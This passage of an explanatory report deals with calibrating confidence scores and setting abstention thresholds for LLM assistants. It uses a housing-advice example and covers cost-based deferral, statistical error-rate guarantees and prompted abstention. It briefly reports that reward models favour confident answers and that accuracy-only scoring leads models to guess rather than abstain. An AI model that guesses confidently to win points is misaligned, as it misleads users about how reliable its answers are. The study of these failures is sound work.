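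One constant may also suit some topics better than others. In Boie and colleagues' medical tests, the average ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Rescaling each topic separately would help, and can improve the ranking of answers from different topics, but the operator needs enough labelled answers for every topic.

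When decisions have the same confidence score, no threshold or rescaling can separate the wrong ones from the right ones. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev-1.13 gave a probability of exactly 1 to 1,819 of its 8,742 decisions, and 102 of those were wrong.

Calculating the score differently can improve the ranking. Du and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, then scaled the results to add up to 1. Accuracy among the 5% of decisions with the highest scores rose from about 95% to over 99%, but the gain was small among the top 25%. The same change lowered accuracy among the top 20% from 98% to 92% for another decision model, D3-27B. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), fine-tuning for calibration also improved the ranking, raising the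 AUROC of a token-probability score from 0.84 to 0.88.

### Comparisons in medicine and law

Bentegeac and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated percentages on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. AUROCs ranged from about 0.70 to 0.87 for token probabilities and from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated percentages. GPT-4o was best on both. They ran these tests in 2024, and some newer models state better-calibrated percentages. Boie and colleagues found an ECE of 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, against 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but had an ECE of 0.094. However, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models are not always better calibrated, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident.

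Boie and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their results don't show whether the percentages could guide deferral. GPT-5 answered 91% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 91% confidence every time, its overall ECE would have been about 0, and the score would have been as useless as score A.

Demir tested whether models notice when the right legal authority is missing. Each item was a passage from a US court opinion that cites a case, with five possible descriptions of what that case decided and a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct description with one from another case. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna stated an average confidence of 91% when it wrongly picked a description for items of this kind. Its ECE was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. In the main test, the probability that four decision models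 gave to "none of these" separated items with the correct description from items without it, with AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.89.

No confidence score is best in every setting. On 500 general-knowledge questions in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), agreement had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for a stated percentage. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that P(True) was close to guessing for three models, while Gemini's stated percentage reached 0.81. Some of the disagreement comes from how the scores are measured, since *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better score can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are the same.

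Probes look promising. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had a lower expected calibration error than the model's stated probability (0.044 against 0.093). Forecasts to which the model gave a probability of 0.93 came true only 70% of the time. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other knowledge questions. But *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites research in which probes failed on qualitatively different tasks, so a probe trained on trivia may not work for housing law.

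Choosing the most accurate model doesn't guarantee a good confidence score either. *System Switch* (2026) compared five decision models that chose the right command 54% to 60% of the time. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate models had the two lowest. Another model's score looked good overall because it was high for easy types of command and low for hard ones, but within each type it was no better than guessing. A housing assistant's score could likewise be high for repairs and low for deadlines without helping to identify the wrong deadlines, so the operator should also measure AUROC on deadline questions alone.

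### How later training changes calibration

A base model, trained only to predict text, usually gives fairly well-calibrated probabilities. Companies then train it to follow instructions and give helpful answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that this later training makes calibration much worse. One reason is that reward models, which grade answers during this training, often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right.

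*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed a family of open models through three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Confident errors increased at each stage, and the final model made them 13.7 times as often as the base model.

Fine-tuning on examples can also repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a Qwen model in three ways on the same data, which included examples of judging its own answers. Fine-tuning gave an AUROC of 0.879 and an ECE of 0.034, while reinforcement learning gave an AUROC of only 0.809. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the damage to its calibration seems reversible, at least on tasks like those in the training data.

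This is largely because ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer equally whether the model gave it a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. Other rewards, such as one based on the Brier score, can favour accurate probabilities. The Brier score penalises a stated probability *c* by (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and by *c*² if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 0.7, and 0.30 if it states 1. According to Demir, TypeSafe trains Jev to match its probabilities to outcomes.

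### Why a high score can still be wrong

Agreement between samples is misleading when they share an error. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model may answer "flu" nearly every time because flu is common in its training data. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to difficult science questions, with 50 samples per question in each run. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of the samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

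Using different models helps only partly. Ding found 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as many as expected by chance. The sample is small, and a few questions may have had faulty answer keys. Requiring models to agree can still remove many errors. When Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if a decision model chose the same option, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, but unnecessary referrals rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

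A long answer causes a different problem, because one score covers both sound and unsound claims. Suppose the assistant writes four correct sentences about repairs, which score 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and a wrong deadline, which scores 0.62. The average is 0.91, the same as the tenant's score, so the answer passes the threshold of 0.80. If the operator scored each consequential statement separately and used the lowest score, the system would defer. This requires more scoring, and an answer with many statements is more likely to fail because of a single low score.

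Even a separate score for the deadline might not have protected the tenant. The retrieved page supported "30 days", so the deadline could well have scored highly. Her location was missing, and Ren and colleagues found that none of the 27 methods they tested checks whether the user has supplied enough information.

Warning a model that facts may be missing does little to lower its stated confidence. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, added a note to 500 medical questions saying the information might be insufficient for a certain diagnosis. GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.80. When they replaced the right option with "insufficient information", GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 81% of the time. Its average confidence fell to 0.69, but 19% of all its answers were wrong with a confidence above 0.8.

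MedConf, which looks for missing symptoms, did better than the other methods. On one set of simulated consultations with Llama 3.1, its AUROC was 0.129 above their average. The housing assistant could do something similar by listing the facts a deadline depends on, such as the location and the date of the written report, and asking the tenant for any that are missing, even when the confidence score is high.

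## Setting the threshold for answering or deferring

The tenant received an answer because her draft scored 0.91 and the operator had set the threshold at 0.80. A round number like 0.80 may be only a guess. An operator can instead calculate the threshold by weighing the harm from errors against the burden of referrals. It can also choose a target error rate and use checked answers to look for a threshold that meets it.

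### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs *W* on average. Referring a question to an adviser costs *R*, which includes the adviser's time and the tenant's wait. Advisers make mistakes too, so let *h* be the share of referred questions they answer wrongly, and assume that their errors cost as much as the assistant's. For a draft with probability *p* of being correct, the expected costs are:

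- answering: (1 − *p*) × *W*
- referring: *R* + *h* × *W*

Setting the cost of answering below the cost of referring, dividing by *W* and rearranging gives the rule:

answer if *p* > 1 − *h* − *R*/*W*

Suppose a wrong answer costs £400, a referral costs £20 and advisers get 3% of questions wrong. The threshold is then 1 − 0.03 − 20/400 = 0.92. Each referral has an expected cost of £32, which is £20 for the referral plus £12 for the adviser's possible error. If a draft has a 95% chance of being correct, answering has an expected cost of £20, so the assistant should answer. If the chance is 90%, the expected cost rises to £40, so the assistant should refer the question.

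The rule goes back to Chow's 1970 work on programs that classify patterns. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general form, in which a program rejects a case if its best option has a probability of at most 1 − *c*(*x*). The term *c*(*x*) is the cost of rejecting case *x*, on a scale where an error costs 1. For the housing assistant, this cost is *h* + *R*/*W*, or 0.08. Because the cost can vary by case, the assistant can have a lower threshold for questions about office hours than for questions about deadlines.

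The threshold never exceeds 1 − *h* (97% here), however serious errors are, because above that point the adviser is more likely to be wrong than the assistant. The threshold falls by one percentage point for each percentage point added to the advisers' error rate, so an operator needs to measure that rate as carefully as the assistant's.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is only partly right to object that the rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The program only has to determine which side of the threshold a case is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a rejection cost of 0.2, for instance, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The housing operator therefore has to find the score above which a draft has more than a 92% chance of being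 correct. If the score is badly calibrated, that point may be far from 0.92.

### When the costs are uncertain

The 2018 paper's other objection, that operators usually don't know how much harm errors cause, is more serious. A wrong phone number wastes five minutes of a tenant's time, while a wrong deadline can lose them the whole claim. The table shows how the threshold changes with the harm caused by a wrong answer, with the other figures unchanged.

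| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| £100 | 77% |
| £200 | 87% |
| £400 | 92% |
| £800 | 94.5% |
| £4,000 | 96.5% |

Guessing too low moves the threshold more than guessing too high. Halving the £400 estimate lowers the threshold by five points, while doubling it raises the threshold by two and a half.

If the cost of a wrong answer varies and the assistant can't tell in advance which questions carry the higher cost, the operator should set the threshold using the average. Suppose three quarters of wrong answers cost £100 and the rest cost £1,300. The average is £400, which gives a threshold of 92%. Using the most common cost, £100, would give 77%, which is far too low. If the assistant can recognise the higher-cost questions in advance, it should apply a threshold of 95.5% to them and 77% to the others.

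The rule can also be used to work out the cost of a wrong answer that a given threshold implies. If the assistant's scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.80 would make sense only if a wrong answer cost about £118. The operator may never have considered that figure, and a tenant who has lost her claim would probably think it much too low. With a threshold of 0.92, the assistant would have referred her question, though only by a margin of 0.01.

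Referral costs also change. If a long wait for an adviser raises the cost of a referral to £60, the threshold falls to 82%. The higher figure reflects the harm a delay can do, since a tenant with a court date next week might not get an adviser's answer in time.

### Coverage and accepted error rate

Coverage and the accepted error rate describe how a threshold performs. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers itself, and the accepted error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. The next table shows both for the housing assistant's 1,000 daily drafts, 80 of which are wrong. The scores are fictitious but well calibrated. Each wrong answer costs £400 and each referral costs £32.

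| Threshold | Answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Accepted error rate | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8.0% | £32,000 |
| 0.80 | 920 | 34 | 92% | 3.7% | £16,160 |
| 0.92 | 820 | 20 | 82% | 2.4% | £13,760 |
| 0.95 | 700 | 12 | 70% | 1.7% | £14,400 |
| 0.98 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% | £18,000 |

The cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.92, as the rule predicts. Referring every question would cost £32,000, the same as answering every question, because the drafts' average chance of being correct is exactly 92%.

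Each step up in the table's thresholds prevents fewer errors per referral than the one before. Raising the threshold to 0.80 prevents 46 wrong answers with 80 referrals, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.98 prevents only seven with 200. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns in the trade-off that Chow analysed.

The threshold is different from the accepted error rate, which is the average error rate across all the answers the assistant gives. At a threshold of 0.92, the assistant's least certain answer has an 8% chance of being wrong, but the accepted error rate is 2.4%. An operator who confused the two and aimed for an accepted error rate of 8% would let the assistant answer every question.

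Any system can lower its accepted error rate by answering fewer questions, so a low rate alone does not show that it defers well. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures the share of wrong drafts that a system withholds and the share of correct drafts that it keeps. At a threshold of 0.92, the housing assistant withholds 60 of its 80 wrong drafts (75%) and keeps 800 of its 920 correct ones (87%). If it referred the same number of questions at random, it would withhold only about 14 wrong drafts.

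### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An operator can estimate the accepted error rate by having experts check a sample of answers, but the rate in the sample may be below the true one by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for this with a procedure named CIC. For the housing assistant it would work as follows:

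1. The operator collects a calibration set of questions like those that tenants ask. The assistant drafts and scores an answer to each, and experts mark the answers right or wrong.
2. For each candidate threshold, the operator counts the answers that the assistant would have given, *n*, and the wrong ones among them, *k*.
3. From *n* and *k*, the operator calculates an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
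4. The operator chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If there is none, CIC reports that the target is unattainable.

The bound in step 3 comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the error rate *u* at which *k* or fewer errors among *n* answers would occur with a probability of only δ:

P(at most *k* errors in *n* answers, if the error rate is *u*) = δ

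Here δ is the chance of failure the operator will accept, usually 5%. If the true error rate were above *u*, a sample this good would be even less likely.

With no errors in the sample, the formula becomes (1 − *u*)ⁿ = δ. To bound the error rate at 2% with 95% confidence, the operator needs *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, which means a sample of 149 accepted answers that are all correct. Each error in the sample raises the required sample size.

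| Wrong answers in the sample | Accepted answers needed | Error rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 0% |
| 1 | 236 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 313 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 386 | 0.8% |

An assistant whose true error rate is 1.9% meets the 2% target, but it would almost never pass a test based on a few hundred checked answers. An operator has to aim for an error rate well below the target or check far more answers.

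If an adviser needs 15 minutes to check each answer, 386 answers take about 97 hours. The operator can shorten this by skipping drafts that score below the lowest candidate threshold, because they aren't included in either count.

A simpler formula based on the normal distribution is unsafe for small samples because, according to *SIFT* (2026), the approximation gives no guarantee for a finite sample. If ten out of ten answers are correct, for example, the usual normal formula gives an upper bound of 0% on the error rate, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is 26%.

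Dong and Shinnou tested CIC with seven open models on two sets of questions, randomly splitting each set 100 times into calibration and test halves. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, got 8.8% of the general-knowledge questions wrong when it answered all of them, close to the housing assistant's 8%. With CIC and a target error rate of 5%, it answered 62% of the questions and got 4.0% of those wrong. With a target of 10%, it answered nearly everything. The choice of bound mattered a great deal at the 5% target, where Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that ignores how rare errors are, produced no usable threshold in any of the 100 splits.

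The sample size and the accepted chance of failure also affect coverage. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses similar bounds for a model that judges whether another model's answers are correct. On general-knowledge questions with a 10% target, one judge gave a verdict on 63% of the answers when it had 1,000 calibration items and 38% when it had 200. Lowering the accepted chance of failure from 5% to 1% reduced coverage from 63% to 53%.

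If the judge's first verdict is too uncertain, their system searches the web and judges the answer again, against a separate threshold, before deciding whether to abstain. For the same judge on another set of questions, with a target of 20%, this raised coverage from 7% to 82%. The housing assistant could also run a second search, or ask for a missing location, before it sends a tenant to an adviser. The operator would then have to count the errors from both attempts together, as Badshah and colleagues do, or the bound would not cover answers from the second attempt.

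### Correcting for several thresholds

Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the operator tries five thresholds, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 25%, and choosing the most permissive threshold that passes makes the operator more likely to select a bound that is low by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds, so with five thresholds each bound must hold with 99% confidence for the final choice to hold with 95%.

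Suppose the operator's calibration set has the same counts as the table of daily drafts.

| Threshold | Wrong / accepted | Error rate in the sample | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5 / 500 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.95 | 12 / 700 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.92 | 20 / 820 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.80 | 34 / 920 | 3.7% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| None | 80 / 1,000 | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.2% |

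With a target error rate of 3%, the uncorrected bounds allow a threshold of 0.95, but the corrected bounds require 0.98, which reduces coverage from 70% to 50%. A 2% target cannot be met even with the uncorrected bounds, although only 1.0% of the sample's answers above 0.98 were wrong.

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, gives a formula for the smallest sample that can pass after the correction. For a 2% target and 20 thresholds, the minimum rises from 149 error-free answers to 297. Trying more thresholds therefore requires a larger sample, even if the operator never uses most of them.

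Fixed-sequence testing avoids this drawback. The operator lists the thresholds in advance from strict to permissive, tests each in order at the full 5% level, and stops at the first that fails. In the example, 0.98 and 0.95 pass and 0.92 fails, so the operator can use 0.95 and keep 70% coverage. The operator needs no correction because the procedure can go wrong only if it passes the first threshold on the list that truly misses the target, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

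The list has to start with a threshold that accepts enough answers. If the strictest one accepts only 60, the bound is 4.9% even when all 60 are correct, and the test stops without finding a usable threshold. Balaji sets the thresholds and the starting point from separate training data, so the calibration answers can't influence them.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) predates CIC but takes a similar approach and also uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. It chooses the most permissive threshold that passes along with all stricter ones, without any correction. Wang and colleagues compared it with conformal alignment, an earlier method that trains a separate model to predict which answers are correct. On commonsense questions with a 15% target, COIN kept 85% of one model's correct answers, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment.

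The argument for leaving out the correction is weaker than the guarantee suggests. Wang and colleagues rely on the error rate's tendency to rise as the threshold becomes more permissive, but it doesn't always rise. Their rule also works poorly at the strictest thresholds. If a threshold accepts only one answer and that answer is correct, the upper bound on the error rate is still 95%, so any practical version has to start at a more permissive threshold.

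CIC also has a gap between its proof and its published algorithm. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided by the length of the list. Their algorithm instead tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold, does not divide δ, and continues after a failure. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires stopping at the first failure. Error rates in their tests mostly stayed below the targets anyway, so the practical difference may be small with large calibration sets. An operator who wants to state a guarantee should still use a fixed list and either divide δ by its length or stop at the first failure.

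### Guarantees that rarely produce a threshold

A procedure can satisfy its guarantee mostly by returning no threshold. The 5% chance of failure, δ, covers all calibration samples, including those for which the procedure returns nothing and so cannot fail. Balaji shows that if the procedure returns a threshold for a share *F* of samples, the chance that a returned threshold is bad can be as high as δ/*F*. If δ is 5% and the procedure returns a threshold for only one sample in ten, up to half of the returned thresholds could miss their target.

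Balaji simulated this with a known true error rate. In one setting, a standard procedure with the Bonferroni correction returned a threshold for only 0.4% of samples. Of those thresholds, 69% missed the target, so the procedure failed for fewer than 0.3% of all samples, well below its guaranteed limit of 10%. Most of the misses were small. In nearly all the settings, the median true error rate was 4% to 12% above the target, so a 2% target would become about 2.1% or 2.2%.

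In CIC's results, with a 5% target on general-knowledge questions, the model Vicuna-7B got no threshold in 99 of the 100 splits. In the remaining split, 5.7% of its accepted test answers were wrong, which is above the target. One split proves little, but it may illustrate why an operator should not keep drawing new samples until a threshold appears.

Balaji recommends reporting how often a procedure returns a threshold, and estimating this by simulation before paying for any checking. Better procedures also return a threshold more often. With small open models, 67 to 158 calibration problems and a target of three quarters of each model's usual error rate, Balaji's version of fixed-sequence testing returned a threshold for 28% of samples, compared with 10% for the Bonferroni version. Average coverage rose from 5% to 16%, which is still low.

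### Misquoted Islamic texts

Language models sometimes misquote the Qur'an and the Hadiths (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did). Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) organised IslamicEval 2025, a competition for systems that deal with such errors. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin observe in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* that the competition required a label for every passage, even when a system's confidence was low. Their study, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds a way to abstain.

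Rushdi and colleagues used agreement among seven model outputs for each passage as the confidence score. Some outputs came from published results and others from their own runs. They chose the threshold on a 60/40 split of the data, using a Clopper–Pearson bound corrected for the number of thresholds. The correction is presumably small because a score from seven votes can take only a few values.

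The system exceeded the best published accuracy on the competition's development data when it abstained on 14% of passages. At 44% abstention it reached 94% accuracy, and the corrected bound also certified thresholds in that region. The certified error rate would be higher than the observed 6% because the bound includes a margin for chance. Rushdi and colleagues did not have the answers to the competition's test set, so they don't claim to have beaten the other systems on equal terms.

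The method should suit quotations from statutes, where an invented sentence can also do more harm than no quotation. But a legal assistant that abstained on 44% of passages would need someone to look up those quotations, or would have to leave them out.

### What the guarantee covers

If the housing operator uses a 3% target and a valid procedure, the chance is at most 5% that the procedure returns a threshold at which more than 3% of accepted answers are wrong, on average over questions like those in the calibration set. This assumes that neither the questions nor the system changes afterwards.

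The 5% is the risk of drawing an unrepresentative calibration sample. If 100 operators each followed the procedure with their own sample, on average up to five would get a threshold that misses its target, and none of them could tell from their sample. The 3% is a long-run average, so an operator that meets it can still have days when 4% of the answers are wrong.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, even one that ranks drafts no better than chance. With such a score, the procedure will usually return no threshold if the target is clearly below the assistant's overall error rate. Badshah and colleagues note that the choice of score affects coverage but not whether the system meets its target.

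A guarantee about the average error rate does not guarantee the rate for any one topic. Suppose 50 of the 700 answers accepted at a threshold of 0.95 concern deadlines, and nine of the 12 wrong answers are among them. The overall error rate is 1.7%, but it is 18% for deadlines and 0.5% for everything else. The operator can calibrate a separate threshold for deadlines, but it needs at least 149 correct answers about deadlines alone for a 2% target. If it wants the guarantees for ten topics to all hold at once, it also has to divide δ by ten.

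The average error rate is also a poor guide to the risk for one tenant. The tenant who left out her location belonged to a group for whom the assistant was far less reliable, but the many users who asked easier questions kept the average low. The accepted error rate also does not measure how bad the worst answer is.

Finally, the guarantee covers only what the checkers count as an error. In tests on free-text answers, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or more. "You have 60 days to file" would probably be counted as correct when the reference answer is "You have 30 days to file", because only the number differs. For advice, an expert has to check whether each consequential statement is true for the person who asked.

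### Weighting errors by severity

The accepted error rate is the same for twelve wrong phone numbers as for twelve missed court deadlines. The cost rule accounts for the difference in severity through *W*, but a statistical guarantee requires a different calculation.

The operator can give each accepted answer a severity between 0 for no harm and 1 for the worst harm it considers possible, and then bound the average severity. The Clopper–Pearson method, which requires each answer to be either right or wrong, doesn't apply to these scores. Hoeffding's inequality works for any values between 0 and 1 but requires much more data. To bound the average severity at 2% with 95% confidence, the operator would need 3,745 accepted answers, none of them harmful, whereas 149 answers, all correct, are enough to bound a simple error rate at the same level.

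Badshah and colleagues mention another method, conformal risk control, which can bound many measures of loss. Balaji points out that it does not apply directly to averages over accepted answers, because it requires a measure that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold can increase the error rate among accepted answers if it removes mostly correct ones. The operator could instead measure the harm from the assistant's answers per question asked, counting each deferral as zero, since that figure can only fall as the threshold rises. The operator would have to account separately for any harm from referral, such as delay or an adviser's mistake.

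For most operators, a separate limit on serious errors is probably more practical. The housing operator could allow 3% of accepted answers to contain any error but only 0.5% to contain one that could make a tenant lose a claim or a home. Each answer either contains a serious error or does not, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies again. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the 0.5% limit, the operator would need 598 accepted answers without a serious error. Its experts should define a serious error before they see the results, because counting a single borderline case as serious would raise the number of answers needed to nearly 950.

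## Training or instructing a model to say it does not know

In the methods described so far, a program outside the model applies the threshold. An operator can instead leave the decision to the model, either by writing a rule into the prompt ("answer only if you are more than 92% sure") or by training the model to abstain. Both approaches can make a model abstain far more often, but getting it to abstain at the operator's chosen threshold is much harder.

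### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that much of the guessing comes from the way developers score models. They published a first version in September 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

Some errors arise when a model first learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai and colleagues prove for a simplified setting that a well-calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

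Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Only one of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

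In a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

### Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, which is above zero when

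*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*) = *t*

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold *t* of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. The housing assistant's cost-based threshold of 0.92 corresponds to a penalty of 11.5. The prompt can express the same rule by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and *t* for an abstention. A developer who wants the model's best guess can set the penalty to zero, so the same questions can test both knowledge and caution.

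Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four frontier models. They ran each model as it was, then again with a check in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The first two score columns show ordinary accuracy with no rule in the prompt, and the last two show the score with a stated penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with check |
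|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check prevented errors in every model but lowered accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would leave it out. When scoring included the penalty, the check raised every score. Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped by itself. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the prompt mentioned the penalty and 0.05 when the researchers applied the same penalty without mentioning it.

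The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. An operator who writes a strict threshold into a prompt therefore can't assume the model will meet it. The proposal is better supported as a way to score models, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

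### More abstention without obedience

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether smaller open models follow a stated threshold. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon gave them factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and PopQA, with Kalai and colleagues' rule in the prompt. Half of the prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

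The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 questions.

| Prompt | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should raise abstention.

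To follow a threshold, a model must treat abstention as a possible reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. The extra line only makes abstention a possible reply, so the 91% alone does not show that the models were following a strict rule. If the housing assistant declined 910 of its 1,000 daily questions at every threshold, its operator could not get it to answer more by changing the threshold.

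The high starting rate of abstention may explain part of the result, but Moon's other results suggest it doesn't explain all of it. Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise, and a model that considered nearly all its answers less than 50% likely to be right would correctly abstain at every threshold. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points. Without the line, the 12 checkpoints declined an average of 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. The figure for one checkpoint was 40%. These decisions are inconsistent if a model's estimate of its chance of being right stayed the same, although the stated threshold might have changed that estimate.

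Moon also ran a test in which the model did not have to estimate anything. The prompt gave the model its own earlier answer and the probability that it was right, and the model had to decide whether to give that answer. At a stated probability of 70%, a model should give the answer if the threshold is 0.5 and withhold it if the threshold is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on ordinary questions still hardly changed with the threshold.

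### The same threshold applied from outside

For comparison, Moon made the models answer every question and had a program apply the threshold. The program used P(True), the probability a model gives to its finished answer being true, rescaled using checked answers.

| Threshold | Answered, extra line | Answered, outside threshold | Accuracy, extra line | Accuracy, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
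| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

The outside threshold controlled how many questions the system answered. At 0.5 it was clearly better than the extra line, because any answer with more than an even chance of being right is worth giving under the scoring rule, and the models with the extra line withheld most of those answers. On the scale where an abstention earns *t*, the outside threshold averaged 0.092 more than abstaining on everything, and the extra line averaged 0.025 more. At 0.75 the difference between the two methods was too small to show which was better. At 0.9 the outside threshold scored slightly higher, but both scores were within 0.01 of the score for abstaining on everything.

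These results overstate how well the outside threshold works, because Moon rescaled P(True) using answers to the same set of questions. When Moon rescaled on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the outside threshold at 0.75 let through 29% of the answers. It scored worse than abstaining on everything and 0.071 points below the extra line. PopQA has many questions about obscure subjects, so the same P(True) probably indicated a less reliable answer there than on TriviaQA. When Moon rescaled on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious but still beat the extra line at 0.5.

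### Larger and commercial models

Larger models respond more to a stated threshold, though not accurately. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o and three large open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA, with thresholds from 0% to 100%. They told each model to rate its confidence silently and to abstain, by choosing an extra option, if the rating was below the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but was far too cautious. When its measured confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. According to Moon's account of these results, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the 10% threshold would almost never abstain.

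The prompt's wording also mattered. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. Unlike Moon's prompt, theirs also spelled out the comparison step by step, so model size may not be the only reason for the stronger response.

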